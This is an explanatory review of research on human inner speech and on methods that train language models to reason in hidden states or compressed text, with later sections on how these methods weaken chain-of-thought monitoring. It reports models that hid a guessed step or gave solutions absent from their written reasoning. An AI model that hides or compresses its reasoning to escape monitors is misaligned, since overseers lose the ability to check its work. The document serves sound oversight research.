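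In a think-aloud study, people speak while they work on a problem, and the researcher analyses the transcript. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who did most to defend the practice, set conditions for trusting it. People should report only what they are attending to, at the time or immediately afterwards, and the researcher should not ask them to explain it. Someone whose thoughts are already in words can say them aloud with little disturbance, but someone thinking in images needs time to find words for them. Asking for reasons is more disruptive, because working out an explanation can change how the person tackles the problem.

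Even under good conditions, a think-aloud transcript is a poor guide to the form of the thought. Vissers and colleagues point out that people who know someone is recording them are likely to speak in complete, intelligible sentences. The transcript can therefore look like expanded inner speech whatever form the thinking took before it was spoken.

Reports about causes are less reliable than reports about content. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain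 a choice, they mostly judge what would plausibly have caused it.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes people supposedly cannot observe, and a reanalysis of a related study found that its participants did have some access to them. The stockings result still fits Ericsson and Simon's position. A shopper could accurately report thinking "this one feels smoother" and be wrong about why it did. Similarly, a perfect transcript of someone's inner speech would leave out any influence that never took the form of words.

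### Muscle activity and brain scans

Electrodes on the skin, a modern version of Lashley's tongue recordings, can detect muscle activity too slight to see. In work that Vissers and colleagues review, the Russian psychologist A. N. Sokolov found that the speech muscles of adults and children tensed more during difficult and unfamiliar tasks. Later researchers found that muscle activity rose above its resting level when people recited something silently, but not when they pictured something. The amount of activity is evidence that someone is using silent speech, but it doesn't show what they are saying.

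Brain scans show that silent and spoken speech use many of the same regions. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) asked eight people to repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly. They found that the louder the syllables seemed to the participants, the more active the areas that control speech were.

Brain studies of silent speech are rarer in children than in adults. Stephan, Saalbach and Rossi (2020), in *Inner versus Overt Speech Production*, recorded electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brains of 29 children aged 6 and 7 as they named pictures aloud or silently. Brain activity differed between the two tasks while the children were preparing to speak, but not while they were naming the picture. In adults it had differed at both points. Silent speech at that age might still be close to spoken speech, but the researchers had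 asked the children to speak as softly as possible to limit movement, which may have hidden a difference.

Fernyhough and Borghi raise a more general doubt about imaging studies. In most of them, researchers tell participants what to say silently, and this speech may differ from the inner speech people produce when they need it. Participants may also talk to themselves during the rest periods that researchers use for comparison.

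### Decoding imagined sentences

The most direct evidence comes from electrodes implanted in people's brains. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people who had lost most or all of their intelligible speech, three to the nerve disease ALS and one to a stroke. Surgeons had implanted small grids of electrodes in their motor cortex, which controls movement, as part of BrainGate2, a trial of brain implants for people with paralysis. Until then, implants that decode speech had relied on attempted speech, in which users physically try to speak. Many users find this tiring.

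Three of the four participants took part in the sentence test. Each saw a sentence on a screen and then imagined saying it, at their own pace, while a computer decoded it in real time. One program estimated the speech sounds from the brain activity, and a language model turned them into likely words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a 50-word vocabulary, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 percent. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates ranging from 26 to 54 percent.

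Decoding was possible because imagined speech resembled attempted speech. The researchers compared brain activity when participants attempted, imagined, heard or read the same seven words. The results mostly supported the possibility that imagined words produce weaker versions of the patterns for attempted words, rather than unrelated patterns of their own. Words that produced similar activity when attempted also did so when imagined, but the differences between words were all smaller during imagined speech. A program trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode imagined speech better than chance.

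*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* had said that imagined speech probably largely bypasses the speech-motor areas. Kunz and colleagues did find a signal there, but only in certain small regions, and several of the other places they recorded from carried too little of it to be useful.

The finding is close to what Watson would have predicted, which is the same speech at a lower volume. But the researchers showed participants whole sentences and told them to imagine saying each one, so the task called for expanded inner speech.

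The researchers also found two ways to keep inner speech private. A signal separate from the shared patterns marked whether a person was trying to speak. Using recordings of both kinds of speech, the researchers trained a decoder to pick up attempted sentences and ignore imagined ones. For a device that reads imagined speech, they tested a silent password that switches decoding on. In a test with one participant, the system correctly identified whether the password had been used 98.75 percent of the time.

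### Silent speech that nobody asked for

Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that they had not requested. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and reproduced it with a joystick. Nobody told her how to remember it, but while she waited to move, the researchers could read information about all three directions from a speech area. To check that they weren't detecting a plan to move her hand, they gave her a single arrow, which hardly needs rehearsing, and then a line drawing to copy, which is easier to remember as a picture. They couldn't decode the directions in either case. The signal was stronger when they later asked her to memorise the arrows verbally than when they asked her to memorise them visually. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only once she had started to move.

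In another test, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. The language model treated every number as independent of the one before, so it couldn't have produced this trend by itself.

Freer thought was much harder to decode. The researchers asked participants either to think of something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, or to clear their minds. They decoded more words in the first case, but most of the output was gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish the output because they couldn't tell whether it matched the participants' thoughts. A plausible phrase is weak evidence of what someone was thinking, since the language model is designed to turn whatever sounds it receives into likely English.

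### People who report little inner speech

Some people say they rarely or never talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) proposed the name anendophasia for not experiencing inner speech. They recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores from 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire, and gave both groups four tasks.

The low scorers did worse on two of the tasks. They were slower and less accurate at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, as "bone" and "cone" do. From lists of five unrelated words, they recalled an average of 3.7 in the right place, compared with 4.2 for the high scorers. The groups performed alike when they switched between adding and subtracting and when they judged whether two animal silhouettes were identical. In an account from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Nedergaard describes some participants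 who, instead of using words, tapped one finger for one kind of task and a different finger for the other.

Nedergaard and Lupyan thought people with little inner speech might be less prone to confuse words that sound alike, but they found no reliable sign of this. People who reported little inner speech remembered about 0.7 fewer words per list when the words sounded similar than when they were unrelated, and people who reported a lot remembered about 0.8 fewer. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, but people who report little inner speech evidently still store words partly by sound. Memory tests may detect something different from what people notice in their own minds.

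Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the results but denies that they show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. The objection is fair, because the low group came from roughly the bottom fifth of questionnaire scores, and scoring that low is far from proof of having no inner speech. Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, responds to both sides that anendophasia is an experience, not a theoretical construct. If so, careful descriptions of individual moments should count for more than memory scores in deciding whether it exists.

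These differences make it risky to generalise from four people with implants, as Kunz and colleagues acknowledge.

### Condensed and wordless thought

There is good evidence that researchers can recover some silent speech, sometimes word for word. In nearly every successful case, the speech was close to ordinary language, and the researchers had either supplied the words or designed a task that limited them to a few directions or numbers.

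Psychologists have tested condensed inner speech far less. Vissers and colleagues think that questionnaires, sampling and rhyming tasks mostly pick up the expanded form, because they depend on what a person can consciously recall or attend to. They consider brain imaging and muscle recordings more promising, though mainly for future work. Fernyhough and Borghi cite indirect evidence that people's speed at reading aloud correlates with how fast they can articulate words, while their silent reading speed correlates more closely with their vocabulary and conceptual knowledge. This suggests that silent reading can drop some of the detail of speech, but it doesn't show what any condensed thought contained.

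Better electrodes might not be enough, because researchers also need a way to check a decoder's output. Kunz and colleagues could calculate an error rate because they knew which sentence each participant was supposed to imagine, but nobody has a correct transcript of a condensed thought. If a decoder produced the single word "wet" from a child who was thinking about the red pencil, the researchers could check it only by asking the child what it meant. Thought without any words is even harder to study with these methods. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding from the motor cortex may work only for concrete verbal activities such as counting, rehearsing a list or recalling song lyrics.

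## Training methods that replace written steps with internal computation

Since 2023, researchers have published several methods for training language models to replace written reasoning steps with internal computation. They choose which steps to remove and can test the model before and after, though most tests have used small models and school arithmetic. The methods differ in how closely training ties the internal computation to steps that people can read. A looser tie leaves the model freer to find its own way of working, and it gave better answers in results from the earliest of these methods. In most later results, a tighter tie gave better answers.

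### Why developers want silent reasoning

Written steps are slow because every token needs its own forward pass. Many leading reasoning models write thousands of tokens per question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe note in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). Even short chains of written steps add time. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues timed a small model on maths problems in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). It took 0.26 seconds per problem with written steps, 0.09 seconds with internal steps and 0.03 seconds when it answered immediately.

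Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also think that words are poorly suited to reasoning. Most tokens in a written chain of thought only keep the sentences fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computation for each. They cite brain scans in which people's language areas stay mostly inactive during reasoning, though this is weak evidence about a network that learned nearly everything it can do from text.

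Another argument is that a hidden state can carry more information than a written token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 65,536 can carry at most 16 bits, while a hidden state of 5,280 numbers could carry 5,280 bits even if only one bit of each number were reliable. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in general terms in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, but warn that the extra capacity may also hold noise and misleading associations.

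Some developers accept that reasoning may become less readable. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) hoped that models would develop methods that were "more efficient, if less human-interpretable". *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges in its ethics statement that silent reasoning may reduce access to the signals that monitoring depends on.

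### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. The term covers two practices that have opposite effects on oversight.

In the more familiar kind of distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the step-by-step solutions of a larger teacher model. If the teacher writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", the student learns to write similar lines. The student's written steps are as easy to read as the teacher's, but the student may not rely on them in the same way.

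In the other practice, the student learns to give the teacher's answers without the text that led to them, going straight from "17 × 24" to "408". An early example is *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), by Ping Yu and three colleagues. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking. According to Hao and colleagues, Yu's group proposed using data generated with complex reasoning algorithms to distil a model that reasons without writing its steps. Because distillation can refer to either practice, an overseer who learns only that a developer distilled a model can't tell whether it still writes its steps.

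All the methods below belong to the second kind or grew out of it. Each uses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target. A program called an optimizer lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters a little at a time, so training has no direct control over anything the loss leaves out. For text, the usual loss is −log P(target | input), which is zero when the model gives the target a probability of 1 and rises as that probability falls.

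Most of the experiments use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Researchers usually train on GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version with about 380,000 problems, most of them generated by GPT-4. The steps in its solutions are bare equations. Researchers usually start with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019.

### Passing on a teacher's hidden states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues used three networks:

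1. The teacher learns to solve problems by writing out the steps. While it writes, it produces a hidden state at every layer for every token, which makes a grid with L layers and T tokens.
2. The student receives the question and L of the teacher's hidden states, one for each layer, and learns to give the answer without seeing the written steps.
3. The emulator learns to predict those L states from the question alone, so that the finished system can run without the teacher.
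4. The researchers then join the emulator to the student and train the pair on final answers only.

The emulator's loss is the squared distance between the teacher's states and its own predictions, summed over the layers:

loss = Σ ‖zₗ − ẑₗ‖²

Here zₗ is the teacher's state at layer l and ẑₗ is the emulator's prediction of it. The researchers took the states from the diagonal of the grid, which runs from the lowest layer at the first token to the top layer at the last. Each layer of the emulator therefore has to cover slightly more of the reasoning than the layer below. Validation accuracy on four-digit multiplication was 100 percent with the diagonal states, 84.4 percent with states from only the top layer, and 29.9 percent with states from only the first token.

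Word problems often have several correct solutions. Someone adding 30 history books to 25 literature books can write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. A network trained to minimise squared distance will predict the average of the two corresponding states, which matches neither solution. The researchers therefore had the emulator choose among several candidate states at each layer and labelled each candidate with the token the teacher was writing at that point. As a side effect, people could read the emulator's choices as words.

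With this method, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96 percent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 2 percent when it used neither the method nor written steps. It ran about five times as fast as it did when writing the steps out. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small got only 10 percent right, which suggests that a model needs enough layers to do the calculation internally. The gain was small on GSM8K, where GPT-2 Medium scored 22 percent with the method, 17 percent with neither the method nor written steps, and 44 percent with written steps.

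The final stage of training improved accuracy and harmed readability more than any other stage. Before it, the emulator's labels looked like the teacher's written steps, and the system solved 9.4 percent of the GSM8K validation problems. Afterwards, it solved 21.9 percent, but the labels no longer made sense to a reader. When the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached 13.0 percent, so much of the gain came from letting the emulator depart from what the teacher had done. The states themselves may have stayed meaningful even though the labels did not. Either way, the loss was computed only on the answer, so training did not reward readability.

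### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports better results with one network and no teacher. In its method, Stepwise Internalization, a model first learns to write all the steps. The researchers then delete tokens from the beginning of the written solution, a few at a time, and keep training the model on what is left.

The written steps for 12 × 34 are the partial products 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. The model reads and writes every number with its last digit first because this makes the arithmetic easier to learn. It writes 48 as "8 4", 360 as "0 6 3" and the answer, 408, as "8 0 4".

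| Stage | Steps the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the steps and y is the answer, the loss begins as

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x)

and after the removal of s tokens it becomes

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

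After t training updates, the number of tokens removed is s(t) = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋, where T is the number of updates in one pass through the data and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per pass. The researchers set Δ to 8. The written solution to a nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, so removing them all takes about 31 passes.

Each removal abruptly changes the training target, so the researchers take two measures to keep training stable. Each time they remove another token, they clear the running estimates from earlier updates that the optimizer uses to make its adjustments, because those estimates stop being valid when the loss changes. They also use "removal smoothing": at each update they remove o more tokens than the schedule requires, where o is random, with probability proportional to exp(−4o). About 98 percent of the time o is zero, and in the other 2 percent the model gets some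 practice at the coming stage.

By the last stage of Stepwise Internalization, the loss is just −log P(y | x), the same loss used to train a model that has never seen any steps. On nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small reached 0.99 accuracy with this method and 0.00 when it trained on answers alone from the start. The architecture and final target were the same, so the difference came from where training began. The internalized model also ran 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite other work that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without training on written steps, by mixing easier problems with harder ones.

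The method recovered less of the benefit of written steps on word problems. Mistral 7B scored 0.51 on GSM8K after internalization, compared with 0.68 with written steps and 0.38 without them, so it kept a little under half of the benefit. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, kept almost none. It scored 0.31, compared with 0.74 with written steps and 0.28 without.

The training is also fragile. Removing 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 made it fail on seven-digit multiplication, and removing tokens from the end of the solution worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. In one pair of nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point, just one model learned the task.

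The last stage of training doesn't require the model to keep the partial products in any form. GPT-2 Small has far fewer layers than a nine-digit multiplication has steps, so it can't be doing one step per layer. Finding out what it computes instead would take experiments on its hidden states.

### Feeding hidden states back in

The two methods above fit the reasoning into the passes the model already makes to read the question and write the answer. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) calls this kind of method vertical. Horizontal methods instead have the model produce a series of unwritten thoughts before it answers. These methods matter more for oversight because they remove the limit on how much serial computation a model can do without writing.

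The best-known horizontal method is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), introduced by Hao and colleagues. In its silent mode, the model uses its final hidden state as its next input without first converting it to a token. Special markers start and end this mode.

Coconut also replaces the written steps in stages. One of the GSM8K problems concerns a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches, lets it grow half an inch a month, cuts it again at 4 inches and pays $100 each time. The question is what he pays in a year. With two silent thoughts for every written step, which is what Hao and colleagues used for maths, the training goes like this:

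| Stage | Silent thoughts | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 4 | 6 | answer 300 |

The loss covers only the text in the right-hand column. Hao and colleagues stress that it encourages a silent thought to help the model predict later text, not to compress the step it replaced. In stage 1, the thoughts can lower the loss by supplying the 2 that begins "2 / 0.5 = 4", but also representing that the grass grew from 2 inches to 4 doesn't lower it further. By stage 4, the answer is the only text left, so the loss no longer rewards the thoughts for helping to predict any written step.

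GPT-2 scored 34.1 percent on GSM8K with Coconut, 42.9 percent with written steps and 16.5 percent with neither. When the researchers skipped the training stages and used six silent thoughts from the start, it scored 14.4 percent, so silent thoughts did not help a model that had not learned from written steps. A model that went through the same stages without silent thoughts scored 21.6 percent, so the thoughts did contribute to Coconut's result. The benefit was smaller in larger models. Coconut raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 26.0 to 31.7 percent, and that of one with 8 billion from 42.2 to 43.6 percent. Hao and colleagues suggest that a large model's long training on text may make the change to silent reasoning harder.

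On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of made-up categories, Coconut scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written steps. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that a model can explore several paths at once in a silent thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe doubt this. They trained single models that could answer immediately, after written steps, or after silent thoughts, and on the logic puzzles Coconut's silent thoughts gave no advantage over answering immediately. The earlier gain probably came from the training rather than from any thinking the model did before it answered.

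### Matching one hidden state

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's weakness on its stages, in which a model can forget what it learned earlier. Their method trains everything at once. A single model plays both teacher and student, and the loss has three parts:

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_align

The teacher loss trains the model to write out the steps and the answer. The student loss trains it to produce six silent thoughts, fed back in as in Coconut, and then the answer. Both versions put "The answer is:" before the answer, and the alignment loss compares their hidden states at the colon. This loss is the absolute difference between the teacher's and student's states, averaged over all layers. It adjusts only the student's state to match the teacher's.

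The researchers chose the colon because the hidden state just before an answer holds a lot of information about it. By that point the teacher has processed all its written steps, and the student has to arrive at a similar state without them. They also had to delete the last written step from the training data, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from it. Leaving that step in lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7 to 31.7 percent. Without the alignment loss, accuracy was 24.5 percent. The model could still write out good solutions, but that skill didn't carry over to answering without written steps.

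With the full method, GPT-2 scored 43.7 percent, compared with 44.1 percent with written steps, and ran about 2.7 times as fast. Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with 1 billion parameters, scored 55.6 percent, compared with 61.6 percent with written steps. When Shen and colleagues applied Stepwise Internalization to the same model, it scored 19.0 percent, below the 30.9 percent it scored when trained on answers alone.

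CODI therefore ties the silent reasoning to the written steps at only one point, after the reasoning has ended. The six thoughts have no targets of their own, so they could follow the teacher's solution or take any other route that leads to a similar state at the colon.

### Tying each thought to a step

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a fault in Coconut, whose accuracy fell to 12.5 percent when they raised the number of silent thoughts to five. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and when the researchers translated them into words, they found mostly numbers, with almost all the plus and minus signs missing.

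Their remedy is a second network, called a decoder, which is used only in training. It receives the silent thought zₖ and has to write out step k of the solution from that alone:

L_step = −Σ log P(step k | zₖ)

The sum runs over all the steps, and the total loss adds it to the usual loss on the answer. If the decoder can't reconstruct "12 / 4 = 3" from the third thought, the loss rises, and training changes the thought until the decoder can. After training, developers can discard the decoder so that it doesn't slow the model, or keep it to read the thoughts.

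Adding the decoder raised Coconut's score on GPT-2 from 36.6 to 44.8 percent, two points above written steps, and training stayed stable with 8 or 16 thoughts. The decoder ties each thought to a written step much more strongly than CODI does, but this doesn't show how the model uses the thought. A hidden state can hold both the written step and other information, and the loss would be just as low if the answer depended only on the other information.

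Chen and colleagues studied more generally what training signal silent reasoning needs. Training on answers alone did no better than leaving out the silent thoughts. Most of the signal reached only the first thought, and during training the thoughts drifted away from the region of hidden states that written steps occupy. Training the thoughts to predict later steps, as Coconut does, helped, and so did training them to be decodable into text, as SIM-CoT does. Forcing them to stay close to a fixed numerical encoding of each step often made results worse. Across methods, models whose thoughts preserved more information about the written steps also solved more problems.

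This seems to contradict the 2023 finding by Deng, Prasad and colleagues that accuracy rose when the emulator no longer had to imitate its teacher. The two findings may be compatible. The emulator had initially been required to reproduce the teacher's exact hidden states, which resembles the rigid matching that Chen and colleagues found harmful, while SIM-CoT requires only that the content of a step be recoverable, in any form. If the findings are compatible in this way, developers who want accuracy have some reason to keep silent reasoning close to readable steps. But the evidence comes from arithmetic problems, where the written steps are already a good method, so we can infer little from it about tasks where a model could find a better method than the one people wrote down.

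### Models that loop from the start

Recurrent-depth models also reason silently, but they have no written reasoning to internalize. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into hidden states, e. A block of four layers, R, then runs r times, each time taking in both e and its own previous output:

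sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

The starting state s₀ is random, and two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token. The model has eight distinct layers, but with 32 loops the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Geiping and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token in 800 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and mathematics, and varied the number of loops at random. The method doesn't need specially prepared solutions, which they consider a major advantage over training on chains of thought. The model can stop looping once another loop barely changes its prediction. It used about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

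Looping made a large difference on hard problems. With a single loop, the model solved none of the GSM8K problems, even with worked examples in its prompt. Its best score, with 32 loops and written steps, was 42.1 percent by the more lenient of two marking rules. Without worked examples, it solved 38.1 percent. So looping can work together with written steps.

Looping places different demands on compute and memory than a long chain of thought does. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop is another full pass through the block and that standard software stores separate data for each loop, so memory use also grows. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse the same storage across loops with little effect on its performance.

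For an overseer, the main difference is that a model that looped from the start has no earlier, readable version to compare with. When a model has been trained to internalize its written arithmetic, a researcher can at least look in its hidden states for the partial products it used to write. It makes little sense to ask whether the steps of a model that always looped became covert, condensed or restructured. The model may have absorbed some methods from the human reasoning in its training text, but the loss never compares an intermediate loop with that reasoning.

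### How much accuracy silent reasoning still costs

Wei and colleagues trained models of four sizes on GSM8K-Aug, which allows a fair comparison. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | Written steps | CODI with the SIM-CoT decoder | CODI | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 42.7 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 58.4 | 56.1 | 52.7 | 28.8 |
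| Llama, 3 billion | 71.5 | 62.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 71.7 | 64.1 | 61.1 | 39.5 |

Silent reasoning works about as well as written steps in the smallest model but worse in the larger ones. The gap widens sharply between 1 and 3 billion parameters but not between 3 and 8 billion. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, which the models had not trained on, the largest model did slightly better on average with silent reasoning than with written steps.

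Later measurements agree on CODI but not on Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe retrained Llama-3.2-1B in 2026 and got 59.4 percent with written steps, 56.0 with CODI, 35.7 with Coconut and 30.1 with no steps. CODI recovered 88 percent of the benefit of writing and Coconut 19 percent. An earlier published score for Coconut on that model was 45.3, so its results evidently depend on details of the training. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) reports 55.5 percent for CODI and 56.1 for SIM-CoT, using the models their developers released, compared with 61.9 for written steps.

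On common-sense questions, the model scored highest with no reasoning at all, at 68.3 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for CODI and 62.9 percent with written steps. A method that doesn't write out its steps can match written reasoning on such a task without having internalized any reasoning, because the task may never have needed the steps.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes LOTUS, a newer system that nearly matches the accuracy of written steps at 3 billion parameters. LOTUS places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer and loops the whole model over all of them several times, so no step has to wait for the one before it to finish. In training, each position has to predict the token at the same place in the written solution, through the same output layer the model uses for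 ordinary text. A separate loss trains the answer. On GSM8K, LOTUS came within one point of written steps, and its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast. When the written solutions were in full sentences instead of equations, it was 6.9 times as fast with about the same accuracy.

LOTUS is further evidence that keeping internal computation close to readable steps can help accuracy. It also shows that doing so requires many written solutions and enough blank positions to cover the steps in nearly all of them.

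These models are still small by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut and CODI on a 4-billion-parameter model, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) went up to 8 billion but noted that most studies use smaller models. The problems are also short, with written solutions in GSM8K-Aug taking about 25 tokens, while leading reasoning models may write thousands. The drawback that Shen and colleagues describe in CODI would probably get worse with longer reasoning, because the training signal from the answer has to travel back through every silent thought to reach the first.

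Developers can also remove only some of the written tokens. When Deng, Choi and Shieber did this with GPT-2 Small, which couldn't fully internalize eleven-digit multiplication, the model kept an accuracy above 0.7 and ran four times as fast as with the full text. Hao and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could write an outline of its reasoning and work out the details without writing them down.

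## Written reasoning that is shortened but not removed

A developer can make reasoning cheaper while keeping it in text by having the model write fewer steps, in clipped phrases or in a vocabulary that nobody else knows. An overseer can still read the text but may not be able to follow it, much as a listener might struggle to follow the private speech of the seven-year-olds Vygotsky studied.

### How chains get shorter

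The simplest way to shorten written reasoning is to prompt the model to keep each step to a few words, as people do in rough notes. This needs no training, and the developer can drop the instruction whenever a fuller account is worth the extra text.

Developers can also delete text that seems to contribute little and train the model on what is left. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30 to 60 percent of the thinking steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to maths questions. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) distinguish highly predictable tokens, which mostly belong to stock phrases that hold the reasoning together, from less predictable ones, which carry the content of the particular problem. They use this difference to compress the chain of reasoning with "supertokens", new tokens that are each meant to stand for a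 whole stock phrase.

A length penalty makes brevity part of the training reward. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, uses this one for maths problems:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × S(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The number z is how many standard deviations longer or shorter the response is than the average correct response to the same problem. S is a function that squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.80. A correct response that is two standard deviations longer gets 0.65, and one that is two shorter gets 0.95. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to give up early.

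Other penalties are more selective. Yuan, Xie and colleagues, in *Shorten After You're Right*, warn that a crude penalty can destabilise training and stop the model from exploring, and they apply theirs only to correct responses. The method of Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalises a long response only if the model has mastered the problem and previously solved it with a shorter response. It cut average length by 20 to 40 percent without losing accuracy. Some shortening may improve accuracy, since *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy in maths and coding peaks at an intermediate length.

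Chains of thought can also change when nobody is trying to shorten them. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that limiting how much text a model can use for its reasoning by itself rewards compression. Ordinary language isn't the most compact way to write reasoning, so training that rewards only the answer could push a model towards a more compact one.

### One problem at four levels of detail

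Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. One of their examples, shown below with their scores, asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

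| What the model writes | Legibility | Coverage | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pythagorean theorem, by name, then √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5 | 4 | 3 | The reason for using this method |
| I must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 | Where the 25 came from |
| A string of random letters | 0 | 0 | Everything |

The loss in the second row hardly matters, because anyone who remembers school geometry can supply the theorem. The third row is more worrying. The line is easy to read, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model squared the two sides and added them, or saw the answer in a leaked key and worked backwards from 5.

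Low legibility is a different problem from low coverage. When a model answers an English question with a full explanation in German, Emmons and colleagues score the explanation 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. They chose this strict rule because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. Translation can make the German explanation readable, but it can't recover the steps missing from "√25 = 5".

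### How readable chains are now

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score chains of thought for legibility and coverage. They first tested the scoring on chains they had deliberately damaged. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a made-up language sharply lowered its legibility score, and removing important steps lowered its coverage score. They then scored the chains of thought that five reasoning models wrote for hard science questions, mathematics problems and abstract puzzles. Legibility averaged between 97 and 100 percent of the maximum, and coverage between 95 and 99 percent.

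The lapses in coverage are more interesting than the averages because they occur where the missing text would be most useful to a monitor. Qwen3 235B sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that never appeared in its written reasoning.

The scores also depend on the scoring model's abilities. Emmons and colleagues note that these abilities determine which steps the model treats as unnecessary, so a very capable scorer may accept gaps that would keep a person from following the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* examines the same problem in low-budget oversight, where a cheap, weaker model may have to follow a stronger model's reasoning.

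Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that all except Claude wrote illegible chains before returning to perfectly readable final answers. Legibility was worse on harder questions. Emmons and colleagues scored only chains that led to correct answers, because hard questions can confuse a model and make its chain messy. That choice probably explains part of why their results were more reassuring. It is reasonable for measuring whether successful reasoning is readable, but a monitor in use has to read the messy chains too.

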